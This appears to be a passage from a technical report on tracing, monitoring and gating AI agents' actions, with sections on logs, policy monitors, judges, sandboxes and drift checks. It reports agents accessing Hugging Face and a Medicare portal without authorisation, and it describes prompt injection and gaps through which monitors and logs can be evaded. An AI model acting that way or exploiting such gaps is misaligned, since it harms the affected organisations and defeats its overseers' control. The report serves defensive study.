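| Position of the control | Paths checked, of 15 | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Full request and headers |
| Gateway for local tool servers as well | 3 | Full request and headers |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
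| Harness permissions plus an HTTP gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

These counts leave out paths where coverage depends on how a firm sets up its system. Adding a gateway to harness permissions provides more information about some actions but covers no more paths. The kernel position covers the most paths, but its records are the least meaningful and include processes unrelated to the agent. Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products and found that gateways were the largest group. The only kernel-level control they found to test was ActPlane, a research system.

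The researchers used their judgement to list the 15 paths, in discussion with two language models. Their runs exercised only four of the paths, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs.

In each run, a program replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. Seven of the actions were tool calls and eight were not. The number of paths is also 15, but only by coincidence. The last row of this table is a calculation, because no run combined the two controls.

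| Control | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) | Total (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions plus gateway | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Both together (calculated) | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The two controls checked no actions in common, which is a good case for using both. The ActPlane result is also a reason for caution about the design analysis. A control in the kernel could check tool calls, but ActPlane checked none of the seven because it doesn't monitor the relevant kernel operations. A supplier's statement that a product works in the kernel is therefore not enough to establish what it covers.

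The calculated total of 14 out of 15 is a share of a test list in which each action counts once, so it isn't a detection rate. A real agent might make a thousand tool calls for every action of another kind, and the most harmful action might be the rarest. When the researchers changed other parts of the system, the HTTP gateway gave the same result with a second harness, and five of the eight designs gave the same results on two types of processor.

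ActPlane was less portable and failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so the researchers had to run it on a fixed version. A firm that updates its operating system could lose a recorder in the same way, perhaps without noticing. Before each measurement, guardscope therefore attempts an action that the control must block, and goes ahead only if the action is blocked and the block appears in the log. The invented firm could run a similar harmless test every hour at each recording point. This would be a simple way to follow the advice from NIST and its partners to validate the monitors themselves.

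### What a complete trace still lacks

Even a complete trace of an agent's actions wouldn't establish why the agent took them. The trace may include the model's explanation, but the same model wrote that explanation and may have left out whatever influenced the action. Investigators can get better evidence by repeating the step with simulated tools. If the agent sends a file to an outside address in 15 of 20 attempts with a suspicious document in its input, and in none of 20 without it, the document is probably the cause. The test requires the exact input and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

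The firm also can't record what an agent changes in other organisations' systems, only the requests it sends and the replies it receives. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies confirmed the connection by comparing their records. Even so, OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's later report gives 9–13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The companies may count different events as the start. Firms could make such comparisons easier by including an agent identifier in every outgoing request, so that the recipient would know whom to contact and which trace to ask about.

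Finally, an ordinary log carries no proof that it is unaltered. The firm can chain the events together with hashes, much as it chains batches of training data. If eᵢ is event number i and H is a hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, changing one event changes its hash and every later hash, but an intruder who can write to the log can also recalculate them all. The firm should therefore send the latest hash to a separate system every minute, using an account that neither the agent nor the log server controls. An intruder could then rewrite at most the last minute of events without causing a mismatch. The separate system should also store the number of events, because a log with its end cut off is still a valid chain.

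A hash chain also preserves false entries, such as a faulty control's record of blocking a payment that went through. In the guardscope measurements, the control's log is therefore checked against the kernel sensor's record, and a refusal counts as effective only if the sensor found no sign that the action happened. Anyone with full control of the machine also controls its kernel and can tamper with the boundaries that AgentSight monitors, although Zheng and colleagues describe these as "tamper-proof". The firm should therefore send kernel records to another machine as soon as they are created.

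### Storage and privacy

Storing the basic records is cheap. Suppose that for each tool call, the gateway and harness together store 12 kilobytes and the kernel recorder stores 50 events of 500 bytes each. The invented firm's 7,000,000 weekly tool calls would then produce 259 gigabytes a week, or about 6.7 terabytes in six months, which would fit on one large disk.

Conversations can take up much more space because the harness resends the earlier messages to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds the same amount of text, storing the full input every time takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units instead of 50. Recording every message as a separate event avoids this repetition. But Greptime reports that such events flooded the records of long conversations and made them hard to search, which is why release 1.37 moved the chat history into the span or a single event. Storing each message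 once under its hash and listing the hashes in the span can avoid most of both problems.

Keeping only a random sample of traces to save space would be a mistake, because a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular harmful action. Filtering out irrelevant events is safer. AgentSight does this inside the kernel by passing on only events from the agent's process and its descendants. The firm could also keep short records of every action for a long time and delete the full text sooner, except during an investigation.

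The full text also carries most of the privacy risk. The customer-service agent's traces contain people's letters, addresses and orders, and a coding agent's traces contain whatever employees type. AgentSight's copy of the model traffic would include any password that appears in a prompt. Kernel records reveal less, but a filename may still include a customer's name.

The harness should remove passwords and access keys before it writes a record, and the firm should limit who can read the records. If investigators may need to know whether the same key appeared twice, the harness can replace each key with a hash computed using a secret value. Investigators can then match the hashes, but someone without the secret value can't recover a key by guessing.

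Investigators may also want a language model to read the traces, which could mean sending the contents to another company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion whose log contained more than 17,000 events and referred to stolen credentials. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which kept the credentials in-house, and reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other firms to choose and test such a model before they need it.

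### The logging duty in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
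- helping the developer monitor the system after its release;
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. It doesn't mention tool calls, kernel records or protecting logs from alteration, so a firm could comply with its wording and still be unable to prove that nobody had edited the log.

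The duty would probably apply to the invented firm's credit model but not to an agent that only answers customers' mail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it takes effect on the same dates as Article 10, which probably means 2 December 2027 for the credit model. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. The guide also treats versioned datasets and training-run records as ways to meet Article 12, because they let a developer trace unwanted behaviour back to the data. The firm's lineage records would serve this purpose.

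*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It argues that many serious failures happen because responsibility was unclear or nobody exercised oversight properly. This reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 requires logs to identify the people involved only for biometric systems, but the advice is good in practice. If an employee approves a credit refusal that the model recommended, the log should include who approved it, what information was on the screen and whether the employee changed anything. Without these details, the firm couldn't tell whether the employee reviewed the recommendation carefully or approved it automatically.

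### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The value of a record also depends on how soon somebody reads it. Detection delay is the time between a harmful event and the alarm it causes. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents provide dates for estimating it. One is the Hugging Face intrusion, and the other is an agent's unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

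| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Affected organisation found it | by 16 July | only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found its agents' role | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July | 23 September |

Australia's prime minister gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The access happened in the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It was still 18 June in the United States.

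Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days of 11 July. OpenAI began its investigation after an alert on 19 July about other activity inside its own systems, and found its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The intrusion itself therefore doesn't seem to have set off an alarm that led OpenAI to it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the agent's access to the portal, then waited at least four more before telling the agency that runs it. It sent the notice to a public inbox, where staff saw it the following day. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay but not the second. The agency's own systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that an Australian investigation would examine why.

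Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records must therefore have existed for weeks before anyone noticed what they contained. If OpenAI had deleted its traces after 30 days, the review might have found nothing. This is a strong practical reason to keep traces for at least the six months that Article 26(6) requires, even for systems that the Act doesn't cover.

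Two incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay, and any average would be too low because it would leave out incidents nobody has found yet. The invented firm can better estimate the delay in its own systems by planting harmless test events in its traces and timing how long they take to trigger an alarm. It should set a separate deadline for telling an affected organisation, starting when the firm first has good evidence of harm.

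## Deciding whether an agent's action may proceed

In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the unauthorised access weeks after it happened. For some kinds of harm, a firm can avoid such a delay by checking each action before it takes effect. A program compares the proposed tool call with a policy, a list of rules about what the agent may do, and then allows or blocks the call.

### What a monitor can enforce

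In security engineering, a program that decides whether an agent's action may proceed is a reference monitor if every relevant action passes through it, the agent can't tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. The idea dates from a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force.

Agents make each of these conditions harder to meet. In the guardscope measurements, neither kind of control alone checked more than seven of the 15 actions. A coding agent that can edit files may be able to edit the settings that limit it. Nobody can verify a language model with billions of parameters, so a model that judges actions isn't a reference monitor in this sense, however accurate it is.

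Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a run and halt it. Fred Schneider published this result in 2000, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites it. Safety properties are rules that an agent breaks at a definite step, after which nothing it does can repair the breach. The monitor can enforce "No refund above €100 without approval" by stopping the refund call. It can't enforce "Every customer eventually gets a reply", because a reply might still come at any moment and halting the agent would prevent it. The firm needs a person to deal with overdue mail instead.

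A monitor also can't fully enforce a rule that depends on comparing different runs. Suppose nobody outside the firm should be able to tell from the agent's behaviour whether a customer has an unpaid debt. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have done for the same customer without the debt, and a single run doesn't show that.

### Rules on one call and rules on history

The simplest rules, such as a limit on refunds, need only the tool's name and arguments. But in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out that the same email can be safe or unsafe depending on what influenced it. To tell the difference, a monitor needs a record of what the agent did earlier.

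Suppose the invented firm adopts the rule that once an agent has read a private record, no message may leave the firm without a person's approval. In simplified Python, the monitor could look like this:

```python
private_read = False
approvals = set()          # only a person can add to this

def before(call):
    if call.leaves_firm and private_read:
        message = (call.recipient, digest(call.text))
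        if message not in approvals:
            return "block and ask"
        approvals.remove(message)
    return "allow"

def after(call, result):
    global private_read
    if result.has_private_record:
        private_read = True
```

The harness runs `before` ahead of every tool call and `after` when the result comes back. An approval covers one recipient and one exact text, so the agent can't get approval for one message and send another. Each approval works only once. The table follows the mail agent through a session.

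| Call, in order | Private record already read? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email the opening hours to customer A | no | allow |
| Look up customer B's order | no | allow |
| Send the order to a colleague in the warehouse | yes | allow |
| Email the order to an unknown outside address | yes | block and ask |
| Email the delivery date to customer B, with approval | yes | allow |
| Email the opening hours to customer C | yes | block and ask |

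The last decision is a mistake. The opening hours are public, and the agent sent the same text earlier in the session without being blocked. The monitor blocks the message this time because it tracks only whether the agent has read something private, not whether the message contains any of it.

The rule would also have held back the reply that contained every customer's orders, but only until somebody approved it. The approver would therefore need to see the whole message, not just its first lines.

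### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control replaces the single flag with a label on each piece of data. Sistla and colleagues use four levels of confidentiality, which are public, internal, sensitive and secret. When an agent combines data, the basic rule is

label of the result = highest label among the inputs.

In their main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks each call separately would have to treat them alike. With labels, copying the inventory into the report causes the report to be labeled sensitive, so the monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second. This still works if the agent first moves the inventory through several temporary files.

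Copying a file doesn't raise the agent's own label, because the contents never enter the model's input. The firm could therefore avoid wrongly blocking the message by giving the agent a tool that sends a named file directly, so that the opening hours would keep their public label. But the paper's fuller policy also depends on the agent's own label, and would block the message again. That is safer, because an agent's choice of file can reveal something about what it has read.

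Text that the model writes is harder to label because nobody can tell which parts of the input influenced a given sentence. The text therefore has to take the highest label of everything the model has read, so labels tend to rise during a session until the agent can do very little.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how their policies affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. One policy used labels and blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text. Without any attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. A second policy checked where each action's arguments came from and whether the user had asked for the action. It allowed some actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

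Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a rule that blocks an outgoing message if both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced it. This rule would cause the same problem at the invented firm. Customers' mail is untrusted and their orders are private, so the mail agent could not answer any question about an order.

A narrower rule could allow a reply if every private record that influenced it belongs to the recipient. It would allow ordinary replies and block the one containing everybody's orders, without asking a person to approve either. The lookup tool would have to return each record's owner. The harness would also have to start a new session for each customer, or one customer's order would count as an influence on the reply to the next customer.

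### What the main systems add

To apply a rule about influence, a monitor needs a record of which events could have influenced others. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps this record as a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have affected it. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow these links back through any number of steps and always finishes. A rule can also require that an approval belongs to the same agent session. In a test with agents that research drug safety, the agents consulted a restricted database without approval 40 times in 15 trials without FORGE, and never with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

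CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the plan for a task from the data the agent reads while carrying it out. It fixes the plan before the agent reads that data, so hidden instructions in a document can't add steps. However, some legitimate tasks depend on what a document contains. If an employee asks an agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's letter, the agent can't plan the steps before reading the letter.

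Somebody also has to write the rules and check them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model draft the policy and a solver look for holes. They reduce each situation to a short form with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, and whether an approval is outstanding. Because the number of possible forms is finite, the solver can search for any form r such that

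policy(r) = allow, but requirement(r) = forbid.

If it finds one, the model revises the policy. If none exists, the policy meets the stated requirement for every possible form. When the system is running, fixed rules make the decision, but a language model may still fill in some of the answers on the form, and a wrong answer can produce a wrong decision.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a Python function, together with conditions that the function must satisfy. The system first resolves ambiguities in the request, then runs tests, and finally uses a program verifier to try to prove that the function meets its conditions. The earlier steps had already reduced attack success to zero on the benchmark, so the proof stopped no further attacks there, though it may matter for rare cases.

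The table gives results under attack, without and with each system. The CaMeL figures come from a version that Zhang and colleagues adapted and ran as a comparison for their own system, so the original may perform better.

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, label policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 72.5% → 34.4% |
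| FORGE, argument-origin policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 72.5% → 63.8% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 83.9% → 71.3% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 72.9% → 51.1% |
| CaMeL, adapted | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 83.9% → 20.8% |
| CaMeL, adapted | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0% | 72.9% → 0% |
| VeriGuard | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4.1 | 63.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 57.1% |

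The rows cover different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AgentDyn is harder for agents that follow fixed plans because its legitimate tasks often require following instructions from third parties. VeriGuard raised task success with three of the four models tested and lowered it with Claude Sonnet 4, from 89.0% to 85.1%. Results against fixed attacks overstate protection because real attackers can adapt to a defence.

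The ActGov rows show a trade-off between security and task completion that a firm could easily overlook. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted about 94% of the AgentDojo attacks without ActGov. Adding ActGov stopped the rest, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by about 13 percentage points. Completion also fell by a similar amount when there was no attack, from 87.8% to 75.5%, and for most firms such tasks are far more common. The trade-off makes sense for an agent that can move money, but less so for one that drafts internal summaries.

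Checking a rule takes hardly any time. On a customer-service benchmark, FORGE's monitor typically decided in less than a millisecond. The agent also spends time dealing with refusals. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 with the argument-origin policy and 10.18 with the label policy. The median rose by only about 6% with the argument-origin policy, so a minority of slow runs probably accounts for much of the increase in the average. ActGov and VeriGuard finish solving and proving before the agent starts work, but both use a language model to extract facts while the agent runs, and a model call normally takes much longer than checking a rule.

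### Checking what a program does before it counts

The systems in the table depend on the tool call showing what the action will do. But coding agents often run scripts, and the command that starts a script may not show which files the script will read or which websites it will contact.

Tether, from Sistla and colleagues, runs the script before deciding whether to allow its effects. It gives the script a disposable layer over the file system, traces its requests to the kernel, and holds any network request at a local proxy. From the trace it infers simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file to this address". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

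The policy in the researchers' tests has 24 rules. They used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the policy meets seven requirements in runs of any length, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover the actions that Tether infers from the kernel trace, so they depend on Tether reading the trace correctly. The researchers tested this inference with generated scripts whose correct interpretation they already knew.

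In a replay of recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted a website that the task didn't mention. Many firms would want to block those 57 anyway. In the other 17, the agent had read files marked as confidential. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the confidential ones, and Tether has to treat the agent as having read their contents.

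The perfect detection rate covers only the 344 runs in which Tether could model every action, which excludes runs with database queries or background processes. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it might make more mistakes on new tasks. The invented firm's order lookup is a database query. Tether can block such queries, but it can't yet tell a query for one customer's order from a query for everyone's.

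Tether's tracing tool also slowed the experiments noticeably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with eBPF, the Linux feature that AgentSight uses.

### When blocking helps an agent finish

Blocking an action usually, but not always, makes a task harder to complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent on simulated airline bookings. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failed runs, the final bookings were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

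Four small checks read the booking database before each change and rejected forbidden changes with a reason. One blocked the cancellation of tickets that didn't qualify. With GPT-4o mini, successful runs rose from 74 to 105 out of 250 (29.6% to 42.0%) when the checks were added. A repetition with 750 runs in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Rejecting a forbidden cancellation, which would make the task fail, leaves the booking intact and gives the agent another chance.

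Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only two of the baggage check's 42 rejections were correct. A firm that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept the baggage check.

The checks didn't help everywhere. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refused forbidden requests, successful runs went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a similar check never rejected anything. Even in the airline tasks, an agent sometimes repeated a rejected request instead of looking for a permitted one, and in one task it failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write and test the checks, so a trial on new tasks would be stronger evidence.

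FORGE produced a smaller gain on the airline tasks with newer models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse.

What happens after a block also matters. Miculicich and colleagues applied VeriGuard's rules with five different responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
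| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and stop the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

A warning alone leaves the agent free to go ahead, which explains the attacks that still succeeded. The firm should therefore stop the call and tell the agent why.

The firm should also decide what to do when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action through, so that a programming error wouldn't block legitimate work. That is sensible for a check on a baggage allowance, but if a message might contain private records, the firm should block it until somebody has repaired the check.

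### Learned judges

A language model can also approve or block proposed actions. It reads the action, usually with the user's request and some of the conversation. Unlike a fixed rule, it can consider what the user probably wanted. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works this way.

Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source version of auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, on the same recorded runs as Tether. They tried it with its standard instructions and with Tether's policy added.

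| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, standard | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Giving the judge the policy prevented many false alarms but let eight more harmful runs through. The judge applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently and could reach different decisions about the same run. With or without the policy, it missed attacks inside scripts because they weren't visible in the command line.

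The comparison favours Tether, because the runs were limited to those it could model and its own developers carried out the test. The overall rates also combine two benchmarks with very different results. Standard auto mode blocked 35.3% of 218 harmless runs in one and 5.7% of 1,372 in the other. A firm can't assume that either rate would hold for its own agents, so it should test the judge on a labelled sample of their work.

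The VeriGuard paper gives some evidence in favour of judges. When a language model judged whether each action complied with the policy, no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested. However, agents completed fewer tasks under the judge than under VeriGuard (44.6% against 57.1% with GPT-4.1, for example). The attacks in that benchmark were evidently easy to detect, but harder to stop without disrupting the rest of the task.

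A judge that reviews an agent's actions is open to prompt injection, like one that scans training data. The firm can reduce the risk by showing the judge the user's request and the proposed action but not the documents the agent has read. The judge would then have less information about whether an unusual action had a good reason.

Another kind of learned check asks only whether behaviour is unusual. Suppose the firm has counted how often each tool call follows another in the mail agent's past traces. A simple anomaly score for n steps is

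score = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(call | previous call).

If, after reading a message, the agent looks up an order 80% of the time and follows that with a reply 90% of the time, that sequence scores 0.24. If it lists the files on its machine 1% of the time and follows that with a reply 5% of the time, that sequence scores 5.48. The firm can block or review sessions above a chosen score.

This method needs no description of an attack, but it measures how unusual a session is, not how harmful. A new product line could make harmless sessions look unusual for weeks. In the order-lookup case, the agent read a message, looked up an order and replied, so it would have received the ordinary score of 0.24. The firm could have detected that leak if it had thought to score the number of rows returned as well.

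### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system refuses certain operations, whatever the reason for them. Nothing has to judge whether the agent meant well. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three restrictions as mandatory for coding agents:

- no connections to websites or servers outside an approved list;
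- no writing to files outside the agent's working folder;
- no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The last restriction also protects the monitor, because those files often list the commands the agent may run. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing them even with a user's approval. People can still edit them directly.

The operating system should enforce these limits because the harness can inspect the command that starts a program but cannot control what the program then does. The operating system applies the same limits to every program in the sandbox, including those that other programs start.

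A sandbox works best when the agent needs little access. If the mail agent can connect only to its model, the mail server and the order database, it can't upload a file to an unknown website. But it can still email the file, because its job requires sending email, so this sandbox would not have stopped the order leak.

The firm could stop that leak by having the lookup tool open the database with an account limited to one customer's rows. The flawed query would then return only that customer's orders, whatever the message contained. The function's injection flaw would remain but do much less harm. NVIDIA similarly recommends keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach and having other software insert them where a request needs one.

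### Why repeated approval wears out

A person who reviews doubtful actions can notice problems that nobody foresaw when writing the policy, but NVIDIA warns that people who face repeated requests get used to them and start approving without looking. Its guidance gives no measurement of how quickly this happens, but the falling share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment at the software company described earlier is consistent with this warning.

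The volume of approval requests alone would be a problem. If 1% of the invented firm's seven million weekly tool calls needed a person's approval and each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take 583 hours a week. That is full-time work for about 15 people, who would probably find nearly every request harmless.

NVIDIA advises against letting one approval cover all later actions of the same kind when those actions break the sandbox's limits, because a person who approves one harmless connection can't know what the next will carry. To reduce the work of approval, it suggests sorting actions in advance instead. The agent may work freely in its own folder, a short list of exceptions needs no approval, and some actions remain forbidden even if someone approves them. A person reviews the remaining requests one at a time.

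The request should make a bad action easy to recognise. Most people would refuse a request that reads "Send 40,000 order records belonging to other customers to one outside address?", whereas "Send reply to customer?" is nearly useless to them. The firm can measure how carefully people read requests by occasionally adding test requests that they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

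### Harm that a policy allows

A monitor enforces the policy as written, and as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, it can't add a condition that the policy's author left out. The firm's rule about private records covers messages but not documents that people outside the firm can open, so an agent could copy an order into such a document without breaking the rule. Their AgentDojo tests had a similar gap. FORGE checked tool calls but not the agent's final answer to the user, and the attacks that still had their intended effect worked through that answer.

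As with code, a formal proof covers only the written requirements. In VeriGuard, language models write both the policy and the conditions it must meet. If they misread the request the same way both times, the proof can succeed even though the policy is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues therefore want users to check the conditions by hand.

Forbidding everything the policy doesn't mention is safer but can stop an agent from doing most of its ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues took a policy developed on AgentDojo and applied it to AgentDyn, which has different tools and tasks. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under a policy developed for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no policy. A firm that gives an agent new tools should expect to revise its policy at the same time.

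Actions that are each acceptable can also add up to harm. If refunds up to €100 need no approval, an agent could pay the same person €90 forty times, for a total of €3,600. A limit on total weekly refunds would stop this, but a limit per person would miss payments spread over forty accounts.

The hardest cases involve no forbidden movement of data or money. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a malicious change to a file the agent has permission to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without reading the content, which no monitor of this kind does. The flawed order-lookup function is another such case. The coding agent that wrote it edited a file in its own folder, as its task required, and a monitor would have been right to allow every step. Only a test or review of the code could have found the flaw before the function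 went live.

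## Repeating the checks and acting on alarms

The order-lookup function passed its tests before it went live, and the firm might never test it again. But the function's libraries, the agents that call it and the list of known attacks keep changing. The firm should therefore store each check's result with a list of what it depended on, and repeat the check when anything on that list changes.

### What should trigger a new check

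*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method of ranking retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. The table extends this idea to the invented firm's data, code and agents.

| Trigger | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New batch of data | Hashes, poison scan and bias scan, then model tests after training |
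| New model or model version | Backdoor scan, coding tests, agent tests |
| Changed tool, instruction file or harness | Agent tests, review of the policy |
| Newly published attack or vulnerability | Scans of stored data, existing code and current models |
| Elapsed time | Web downloads, dependencies, hosted models, the monitors themselves |

An agent's test results apply only to the combination of model, harness, tools and instructions that the firm tested. Changing the model requires the most retesting. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a user's question may pass through several model calls, such as a safety check, a rewriting step and the answer. Each call needs retesting when the model changes, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

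A firm that rents a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They repeatedly sent each service the letter "x", recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply, and looked for shifts in the averages. The estimated number of changes per service varied by provider. For example, it was about 0.8 a year at Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one.

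It costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, so the firm could use it to decide when to run more expensive tests. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. For the others, the firm has to repeat its own tests on a schedule.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a test result that may have gone out of date within a day. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but the difference could also be chance, because the same model can give different answers and they ran each prompt only three to five times. They couldn't tell which it was because the web interface they used didn't show an exact version number.

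### Comparing a new version with the old one

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's behaviour:

drift = share of test requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 15 of 500 requests have a different outcome with the new version, drift is 3%, and someone can read those 15. To allow for chance, the firm should first run the old version twice and see how often the outcomes differ. The measure doesn't detect changes within an outcome. For example, a correct answer and a wrong one both count as "answer", so the firm also has to score the content.

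An overall score can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a coding agent passes 60 of 80 ordinary tasks and 18 of 20 security tasks. After an update, it passes 72 ordinary tasks and 12 security tasks. Its total rises from 78 to 84, but its security failures rise from two to eight. Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend setting a minimum score for each risk category and blocking the update if any category falls below its minimum.

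Even an update that passes its checks should reach only a few users at first. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba does this with the software that runs its language models. Engineers compare the new version with the one already in service on errors, odd outputs and speed. If the new version does worse, Alibaba pauses the release and may return to the old one. Alibaba also checks that the planned comparisons ran, so that a missing result doesn't count as a pass.

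### How repetition produces false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate sounds strict, but if the firm runs it every day, it will cause about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, the expected number falls to about one every three years, but the chance of at least one in a given year is still

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

With ten independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 97%. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but makes the test more likely to miss a small, lasting change. Adding up evidence over several days works better.

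The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h.

Here xₜ is the day's measurement, k is a reference value a little above normal, and h is the alarm threshold. Measurements above k raise the total and measurements below k lower it, but the total never falls below zero, so a long period of normal measurements doesn't offset a later rise.

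Suppose the firm gives its coding agent the same 100 tasks every day, and about ten of the answers normally cause a security warning, with a standard deviation of three. The firm sets k to 11.5 and h to 12. After day 5, the supplier changes the model without notice.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
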